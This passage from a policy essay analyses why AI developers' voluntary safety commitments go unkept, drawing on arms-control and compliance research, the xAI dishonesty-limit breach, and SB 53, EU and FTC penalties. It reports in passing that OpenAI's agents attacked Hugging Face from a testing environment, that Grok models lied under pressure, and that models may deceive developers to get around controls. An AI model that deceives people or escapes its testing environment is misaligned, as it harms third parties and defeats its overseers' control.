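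OpenAI may have discovered the access long after it happened, so the gap of about three months does not by itself show that it concealed anything. But the gap does show how much a government depends on the company to disclose such access. The operator of a website can search its own logs, but it may not notice one odd visitor among many and may have no way to trace that visitor to a particular developer's training run. The companies also hold most of the information about how many such cases there are. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

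The earlier arithmetic also applies to self-reporting. Suppose a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out, and the company would lose 50 if it did. The expected loss from hiding it is 5. If reporting it brings a certain loss of 8 from bad press and official questions, a company that weighs only these losses will stay silent. If outside checks raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected loss from hiding rises to 10, and the company does better to report. Inspections can therefore lead companies to report incidents that inspectors would not have found.

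### The cost of being inspected

Even honest companies may have reason to resist outside checks, and research on arms control suggests why. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that two states that both want to avoid an arms race seldom let each other's inspectors in because inspection reveals too much. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A deal has to make a state transparent enough to assure the other side while leaving it secure, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

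They work this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other watches. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs the state k in each period and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the state than being caught and punished. The left side is what the state risks by cheating. S is the total surplus that the deal creates, from which the watching state can reward compliance, and δ is the weight on the next period. The cheating state loses that reward if the arming succeeds, because success becomes known. If the arming fails, the other side's intelligence detects the attempt with probability τ, and the cheating state loses the reward then too. When λ is 5% and τ is 10%, the chance of losing it in any period is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

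Inspections make cheating easier to detect and therefore less attractive. In the model, they can also give the inspecting state information that would help it in a conflict, which could tempt it to abandon the deal and use what it has learned. If this risk rises quickly enough as inspections reveal more, they cause the deal to collapse.

The same thing can happen with companies. Suppose deterrence requires a 20% chance of detection, an agreement is worth 8 to the company under inspection, and every ten percentage points of detection expose trade secrets worth 3. The company will accept a chance of detection up to about 27%, which is enough to deter violations. If every ten points expose secrets worth 5, it will accept no more than 16%, which is too low for any agreement to work.

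Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three historical cases, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide, in their account, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could never reassure the world enough, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without an inspector. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from a distance.

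Older scholarship put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents win mainly because neither state will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from events such as leadership transitions can make arms control possible.

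METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as protecting commercial secrets and withholding "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also suits the company, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot weigh the safety concern against the company's interest.

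The comparison with states is limited because the inspector in Coe and Vaynman's model is the adversary. A company can instead admit a third party that sees its secrets and publishes only its conclusions, which reassures rivals without revealing the secrets to them. METR could publish its highest-level judgement of the risk, though not most of its best evidence.

### Audits and chip counts

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to turn such arrangements into a profession. They would have auditors verify developers' safety claims with deep access to confidential information, and examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. They define four assurance levels by how much an auditor has to take on trust:

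- Level 1, the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company and mainly confirms the properties of a particular system.
- Level 2 uses more non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, and assesses risk across the company.
- Levels 3 and 4 take progressively less for granted, and at level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

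Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, an audit could confirm that a company ran a promised test, but could not rule out that it was hiding another model. Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, so an audit should lapse when the system changes significantly. Brundage and colleagues would limit auditors' dependence on clients by requiring them to disclose financial ties and by creating a body that can revoke their accreditation. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably gain work if companies adopted the scheme. Their openness about what audits cannot yet do counts in the scheme's favour.

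Governments that don't trust each other may not trust each other's auditors, so some researchers propose verifying agreements between states by monitoring computing power instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Under a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, the developer would keep records showing how the snapshot was produced, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

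Such a system could confirm roughly how many chips a country has and, if the snapshots worked, whether anyone had used them for a training run above an agreed size. It could not confirm that a developer had tested a model properly, guarded its weights, or used it responsibly. It would also miss dangerous models that need little computing power, and these become more common as training methods improve. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, large data centres resemble the warships of the 1920s, because outsiders can count them without learning much else. Checking what the chips are doing could reveal more, as boarding a ship would, so states may resist it.

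### Breaches in plain sight

Better checking would not fix failures that are already public. Anyone can look up which Seoul signatories have published no safety framework, and xAI missed the deadline in public view. The chance of detecting these failures was close to 100%. In the example at the start, a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter a breach that gains 10, because the penalty was 50. If the penalty is only 8, the company still comes out ahead even when it is certain to be caught.

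## What happens after a known breach

In August 2025 xAI broke a rule it had published days earlier. The rule set a numerical threshold, and xAI itself ran the test and published the score that showed the breach, so neither loose wording nor weak verification can explain what followed.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

On 10 February 2025, the day of the Seoul deadline, xAI (2025) published a draft framework that applied only to future models "not currently in development". It promised an updated version within three months and missed that date as well, according to Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025). The full framework, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), allowed a model to be deployed only with "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

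xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a rate of 71.9%. xAI announced the model two days later and said it had "quietly released" it the previous week under a codename. The first users may therefore have had the model before the framework came out, but xAI replaced it several times during this trial, and the earliest version may have scored differently.

xAI never mentioned the limit in its model card, so its defence was weaker than Gallagher's summary of it, which is that the limit did not cover a coding model. The company wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But it also acknowledged in the card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the tests. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points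 out that the limit had no exception for particular uses.

xAI had a better defence that it didn't use. At the end of the August framework, it had written that for some types of release the expected benefits might outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. A coding model could arguably qualify. But xAI's example was a release to trusted parties who would use a model for cyber defence, which is far from giving a model away through popular coding tools. And a limit that a company can override whenever it expects enough benefit isn't much of a limit.

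The case of Grok 4 Fast, a general-purpose model, was harder to excuse. Its dishonesty rate was 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). A short instruction to be truthful reduced these rates to 21% and 54%, so the rate without reasoning was still above the limit. The card is inconsistent about whether the released model had such an instruction. Gallagher reports a rate of 49% for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking.

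No government or fellow signatory is known to have penalised xAI. Critics wrote about the first breach, and a week later a blogger noted that xAI had not replied. GitHub Copilot was among the tools that offered the coding model free at launch, according to TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1*. Its owner, Microsoft, had also signed the Seoul commitments. xAI (2025) kept its limit for the honesty test in the framework it published in December to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. By April 2026 the company was using "a modified version" of the test, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), so new scores are hard to compare with the old limit. In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) dropped the limit without setting a new one, and promised to proceed only if it determined that the risks were "acceptable". Three months later it signed the White House Accord.

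The breach may not have endangered anyone. The blogger who criticised it also thinks that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a regulator might reasonably have had higher priorities. Gallagher partly disagrees, arguing that loss of control is a greater concern with coding agents than with chatbots. Either way, other signatories could see that a company had exceeded a published limit by 22 points and faced only some bad press as a result.

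### Why signatories leave punishment to others

Signatories can punish each other by refusing to distribute a model, stopping sales of cloud services to its developer, expelling a member from an industry forum, or criticising it in public. Each of these has a downside for the punisher, whether lost sales, retaliation or closer attention to its own record. But punishment makes the agreement more credible, which benefits every signatory, including those that didn't help.

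Suppose that punishing one offender would deter others, and that this deterrence is worth 3 units to each of twenty signatories, or 60 in total. A company that punishes the offender would give up 5 units and gain only 3, a net loss of 2, so no company does it even though the group would benefit.

A lower cost helps less than one might expect. If punishing costs 1.5, a company would rather do it than see the breach go unpunished, but would still prefer that another company did it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If all the signatories are alike and cannot coordinate, each acts with some probability, and in equilibrium the chance that nobody acts is

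(c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

where c is the cost of punishing, b is the benefit to each signatory and n is the number of signatories. With c at half of b, the chance that a breach goes unpunished is 25% for two signatories, 44% for six and 48% for twenty. Adding signatories makes punishment less likely, because each has more others to wait for.

Rival companies have more reason than most to publicize a breach, because damaging a competitor's business may win them some of its customers. But outsiders discount an accusation that benefits the accuser, and few AI companies have a good enough record to want theirs compared.

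A government can pay for punishment out of taxes, so no company has to bear the cost, but the same problem then arises among states. The country that hosts a developer bears most of the economic cost of restraining it, while people everywhere share the gain in safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes the Trump administration's approach to AI as largely hands-off and gives the race against China as the stated reason. California faces similar pressures at a smaller scale. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of the state's members of Congress intervened over SB 1047, an earlier and broader safety bill, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying also weakened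 the law that replaced it.

### Management or enforcement

Scholars of international law have argued since the 1990s about whether agreements need penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and reconsidering every obligation each time it applies would take a lot of work. When states fall short, the usual reasons are ambiguous language, limited capacity to carry out the promise, and the time needed for social and economic change. Sanctions are costly, and governments seldom use them. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend managing compliance through transparency, help for states that struggle to comply, and procedures for settling disputes.

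George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*. They accept that compliance is often high and enforcement rare, but suspect this is because most agreements require little more than states would have done anyway. They define an agreement's depth as the size of the change it requires. Deeper agreements bring larger gains, but also a larger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishment.

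Under the condition C ≤ p × F + R, a company keeps a promise if doing so costs no more than the expected penalty for breaking it plus the value the company places on its word. Suppose each day of delay costs a company $5 million, it values its word at $30 million, and there is no penalty. It will keep any promise to delay for up to six days. An observer who studied only five-day promises would find perfect compliance and might conclude that penalties are unnecessary. But the company would break a promise to delay for ten days unless the expected penalty were at least $20 million.

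The two theories make different predictions about AI commitments.

| Question | Management | Enforcement | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which promises fail? | Vague ones, and those that need skills or staff | Those that cost the most to keep | Companies weakened promises to halt, but also neglected cheap ones |
| Who fails? | Signatories with the least capacity | Signatories with the most to lose by complying | Large developers published the most, and several then loosened their pledges to pause |
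| What happens over time? | Signatories catch up | Failures last until somebody makes them costly | Some companies delivered late, but the count of Seoul frameworks stayed at twelve from March to December 2025 |

The management theory explains delays well. xAI eventually finished its framework, and most of the developers that were slow to give the UK's institute access to their models eventually did so. The theory also fits the higher scores of the Frontier Model Forum's members, which have more staff and share technical guidance. It explains the xAI breach much less well, because the limit was clear, xAI could run the test, and it needed no extra time to hold back a model it had not yet released. A shortage of staff also doesn't explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have large safety teams, weakened their promises to pause.

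The enforcement theory explains those pledges better, since a long pause is about the deepest commitment a developer can make. It has more trouble with shallow promises, which companies should keep even without penalties, because six of the twenty Seoul signatories published nothing at all. The theory can fit this case if those companies put almost no value on their word, so that even a few months of staff work was too much, but with that assumption it no longer predicts which shallow promises will fail. The burdensome pauses of 2026 also happened without any formal penalty, though fear of lawsuits may have had some of the same effect.

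Nobody has really tried the management approach either. Chayes and Chayes described an institution that reviews reports, asks a party to explain a failure and offers help. No institution does this for the Seoul commitments, so xAI never had to explain its score to anyone but journalists and bloggers. The record shows that promises without management or enforcement do badly when keeping them is burdensome, but it can't show which remedy would work better.

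### Penalties in law

SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's own promises legally binding. The other laws in the table apply to signed commitments less directly. The fourth column shows how long a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would take to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty.

| Law | Conduct it covers | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a framework, false statements, unreported incidents | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
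| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 to 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 for each violation of the order | Varies |

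Only California's attorney general can seek the SB 53 penalty, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). If following its framework would cost a company $50 million in delay, one $1 million penalty would equal 2% of that, even if the attorney general were certain to win. The total could grow if a court counted many violations, such as one for each day or model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions.

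The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework, and no penalty has followed.

The year's most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, fell mostly outside the law. California said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53,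 also wrote a broader bill that he thinks Governor Newsom should have signed.

SB 53 had purposes besides deterrence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents it as a way to generate evidence for later policy, since companies hold most of the expertise and governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too soon. If the law is meant to produce evidence, a reporting threshold that excludes the Hugging Face attack is a worse flaw than a small penalty. The first annual state reports on incidents are due from January 2027, according to ZwillGen. In November, California also recommended new legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

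The EU can impose much larger fines than SB 53 allows. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue is $1.2 billion. If compliance costs $50 million, a 4.2% chance of paying that fine is enough to deter a breach, whereas under SB 53 even a certain fine would not be. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. But it can act on a broken Seoul commitment only if the developer has also breached a duty in the Act. The Commission had announced no fine by early December, which is unsurprising after four months.

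American deception law applies to what a company tells the public. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, whose terms they had chosen themselves. The first case usually ends in an order, and the large penalties come later, if the company violates that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

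In principle, the FTC could treat a safety framework the same way. It would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which could be hard because few people read a developer's limit on dishonesty before choosing a coding tool. A precise limit like xAI's also exposes the developer to more legal risk than the White House Accord's wording, "we believe each company should".

### Legal action in 2026

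On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had launched ChatGPT through deceptive practices and disregarded warnings about its safety (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Two months later, a group of states wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face, accusing the company of failing to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Fifteen states joined the demand, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

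The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The day before Engadget's report, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. California's attorney general brought his own case in November.

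By early December none of these actions was known to have produced a fine. But they weaken the claim that host governments never act against their own companies, since both the federal government and California have acted against companies based in California. President Trump has presented enforcing the law as the alternative to new rules, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, according to The Indian Express. Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, whose aims favor American leadership in the industry, so the FTC's independence will matter if the investigation finds violations.

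Most of this activity followed harm to somebody. After the attack on Hugging Face, the states could point to a victim. The FTC is a partial exception, because it took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack. xAI's breach had no identifiable victim and drew no comparable response. Prosecutors have limited staff and good reasons to start with cases where someone was harmed, but safety commitments mainly concern what companies do before anyone is hurt. If companies expect legal action only after an incident, they have less reason to keep a promise when breaking it probably won't lead to one.

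### Anthropic's two documents

Legal penalties can also change what companies promise. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and already had the most detailed framework in the industry, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, the new document is much thinner and defines tiers of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards at each tier.

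Anthropic explained in December 2025 that the compliance document would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is a reasonable way to divide them, because a company that may have to defend every sentence in court will be reluctant to write down goals it might miss. Keeping two documents let Anthropic go on publishing such goals, so readers lost no information. Gallagher objects that the detailed promises are in the policy without legal force, and that the compliance document contains few promises. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would probably find full compliance.

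A $1 million penalty could influence even a company worth hundreds of billions, perhaps because removing a promise costs far less than keeping it. Suppose a safeguard would cost $50 million, the expected penalty for skipping it is $1 million, and leaving the promise out of the legal document would cost $200,000 in criticism. The company would leave out the promise, because that costs less than either the penalty or the safeguard. A higher fine does not solve this, because it also makes leaving out the promise more attractive. The company has to include the promise only if the law specifies what a framework must contain, which is why Gallagher wants minimum standards as well as audits.

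xAI's record fits this reasoning. Its limit on dishonesty acquired legal force in January 2026 and was gone by July. But xAI also rewrote the framework to follow the terms of the EU's code, and may have dropped the number for that reason.

SB 53 does little to stop a company from weakening its framework, since the company only has to publish the changes and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic did not need that provision when it abandoned its pause pledge in February 2026, because the pledge was in its voluntary document.

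## Signing without changing what the company does

Penalties work on signatories that weigh the gains from breaking a commitment against the consequences, but some failures involve no such decision. A company may sign because it already does what it is promising, or because signing improves its reputation and it sees no need to change. In other companies, the executives who sign are sincere, but the staff who test and release models lack the time, money or authority to follow through. Political scientists use the term selection for the question of who joins an agreement and why. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a formal policy that does not govern its practice.

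### Who chooses to sign

Suppose signing is worth V to a company, in good press and a weaker case for regulation. In the terms of the condition for compliance, the company then pays C if it complies and p × F + R if it doesn't. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so it signs when

V > min(C, p × F + R)

The table shows three companies for which signing is worth $10 million. Costs are in millions of dollars.

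| Company | Cost of complying | Cost of a breach | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already complies | 0 | 60 | Signs and carries on as before |
| Places little value on its word | 50 | 2 | Signs and carries on as before |
| Places a high value on its word | 50 | 60 | Declines to sign |

Only the last company would change its conduct if it signed, which is why it doesn't sign. Signing has therefore had no effect on compliance, but an observer who saw that half of the signatories comply and the one non-signatory doesn't might conclude that it raises compliance by 50 percentage points. If signing were worth $55 million, the last company would sign too, and would change its conduct. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a company is careless, since the company that refuses may be the one that takes the promise most seriously.

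### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is the best-studied case of companies signing a joint code that carries no penalties. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Several well-publicised events damaged its reputation, above all the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds. The association did not require outside checks and had expelled nobody for poor performance.

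King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these plants, and between 130 and 160 of them were members. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that figure.

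Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so the industry's reputation mattered a great deal to them. They also polluted more than companies of similar size in the same sector. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies gain most from shared advice and from the protection of being able to say, after an accident, that they followed accepted practice.

After joining, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. This result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. It is safer to conclude only that members improved no faster than non-members. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the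 period, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions could easily have credited the programme with the decline.

Later studies disagree about the programme's effects. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. One of their methods used membership of the trade association before the programme existed, when a company could not have joined for the programme's sake. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel more than three years of the industry's average reductions. This implies that membership itself made companies pollute more, not just that heavier polluters joined. But the estimate assumes that early members did not differ from other companies in other ways that affected pollution.

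*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that participation did reduce accidents. Both results could be right, because a company has more reason of its own to follow the safety codes. An accident damages its plant and injures its workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

Responsible Care made third-party certification mandatory in 2005, but this does not seem to have solved the problem. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that effective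 ones are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

The programme may still have given its members what they wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company did more harm to others in the industry after a major crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory institution. If a joint code protects its members' reputations whether or not they improve, companies have a reason to join but little reason to improve.

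### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

Political scientists have argued over the same problem in international law, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty as a case. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Simmons (2000) estimated in *International Law and State Behavior* that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories. In her view, going back on its policy did more damage to a government's reputation once it had signed.

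Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to test Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's suspicion that states sign what they already intend to do. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged a country to sign only once it had removed most of its restrictions. Von Stein built a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to liberal policies, that might lead a country both to sign and to comply. In this model, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect afterwards. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the apparent effect to selection.

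Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already expect to comply and give them more to lose if they change course in a crisis. They also found a serious technical fault in von Stein's model, which treated more than 1,200 observations as almost certain to be signatories. When they removed only the model's correction for selection, the estimated effect in the first year rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, such as how each handled time.

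Using their own method, they paired new signatories with similar countries that had not signed. The year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). This is reasonable evidence that signing constrained countries somewhat, but the interval is wide, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries.

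Both sides accept that Article VIII screens its signatories. Markets could learn something from a signature even if it had no other effect, because a country usually had to change its policy before signing. The hosts at Seoul set no comparable requirement, so a company could sign first and write its safety framework later. A future host could admit only companies that had already published a framework. A signature would then be more informative, but fewer companies could sign.

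### Policies that do not govern practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation might adopt a policy sincerely and still not follow it. Organisations need support from governments, customers and professional bodies, all of which expect certain offices, plans and procedures. Adopting these brings legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. Following them strictly would often interfere with the work, so managers keep them separate from daily practice and avoid checking closely whether the two match. This gap can persist without anyone lying, because everyone assumes in good faith that their colleagues are doing their part.

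Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the rule, but doing so does little to achieve the rule's goal. They expected the second form to spread as outsiders demanded more evidence of implementation, because an organisation under scrutiny will do what others can count.

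Meta's whistleblowing policy is a likely example of policy–practice decoupling. In its index, the Future of Life Institute considers the written policy reasonable but finds that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Responsible Care allowed means–ends decoupling. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but didn't specify an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

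An AI company could run every test in its framework, and an auditor would confirm full compliance, even if the tests were poor measures of whether a model is dangerous. Better verification helps prevent policy–practice decoupling, but it can worsen means–ends decoupling if staff put their effort into whatever the auditor checks.

### From a signature to a release

Several groups handle a commitment before it affects a model. Policy staff negotiate the text and executives approve it; a safety team turns it into thresholds and tests; product leaders set release dates; and executives settle conflicts. The commitment can be lost at any of these four stages without anyone deciding to break it. If each stage independently has an 80% chance of preserving the commitment, it survives all four only 41% of the time.

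A safety team may not get the resources its company promised. In July 2023, the month of the White House commitments, OpenAI pledged on its own to spend, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike announced the pledge and led the research team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

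OpenAI had not published a yearly schedule, which makes the shortfall harder to measure. If it had secured 100 units of computing power, it had promised the work 20 units by mid-2027. An even schedule would have required about 4 units by the time the team closed, but a plan to provide most of the computing power later could have required much less. OpenAI also said that other research teams would continue the work. Still, the leaders of the effort evidently could not get what the company had publicly promised them, even though one of them was its chief scientist.

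Release dates can also leave too little time for testing. Suppose a safety team needs 20 days to test a finished model but receives it 10 days before launch. The team can shorten the tests, test an earlier version, or ask for a delay. Only a delay would fully meet a promise of thorough testing, but it is also the only option that requires someone else's permission. A team that has to ask for a delay at every launch will probably ask less often over time.

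When the safety team and the product leaders disagree, the result depends on who has the final say. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and recommends what to do, but leadership can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. At Google DeepMind, the institute says, it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment" independently of executive leadership. Such a body may exist, but outsiders don't know of one. The institute also says xAI has no procedure for deciding whether to deploy a model that has crossed a threshold. That would help explain how xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty.

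One argument for leaving the decision with executives is that they answer for the whole company, while an advisory group can be wrong or too cautious. OpenAI also said in 2024 that a safety committee of its board could delay a release, so on paper, management is not the only check. Executives can also use their authority to stop, as OpenAI's did several times in 2026. But the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable are also responsible for revenue, and safety staff who expect to be overruled may not press their case.

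Smaller signatories may lack the staff to get that far. Three full-time specialists are 0.1% of a company of 3,000 people and 6% of a company of 50. Writing a framework takes little expertise, but testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists, and many developers employ none. Scholars in the management school of compliance would recommend help instead of penalties for this kind of failure.

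Limited capacity is a weaker excuse for a company that can afford to train frontier models. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which has one of the largest data centres in the world. It also reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models and sometimes dismiss them. A company whose leaders doubt the danger might not write its framework even if it had enough staff to do so.

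### How a commitment can help insiders

Some insiders say that written commitments changed what their company did. Karnofsky, who later argued for loosening Anthropic's policy, credits the earlier version with making it harder for users to jailbreak its models, that is, to get around the safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models that resistant to jailbreaking without a very similar policy.

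His explanation is almost the reverse of decoupling. Strong safeguards required work from many departments with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build filters into the systems that served customers, and other staff had to deal with complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partner companies ran the same filters. Without a shared policy, only some departments would have made this a priority, and one gap could have defeated the other safeguards. Because of the policy, everyone knew the company had already chosen the goal. It also gave a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a reason to be involved in each decision.

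A commitment can therefore change who has to justify themselves. An employee who wants a delay would normally have to show that the risk justifies it, but once the company has made a commitment, the manager who wants to go ahead has to explain why the company should break its word.

Karnofsky helped to devise this kind of policy, and nobody can know what Anthropic would have done without one. He is also unsure whether the safeguards were worth all the effort put into them. He thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security, because staff concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of ordinary security work. That would be a mild case of means–ends decoupling. The policy also had less influence where it set higher standards that staff saw no practical way to meet.

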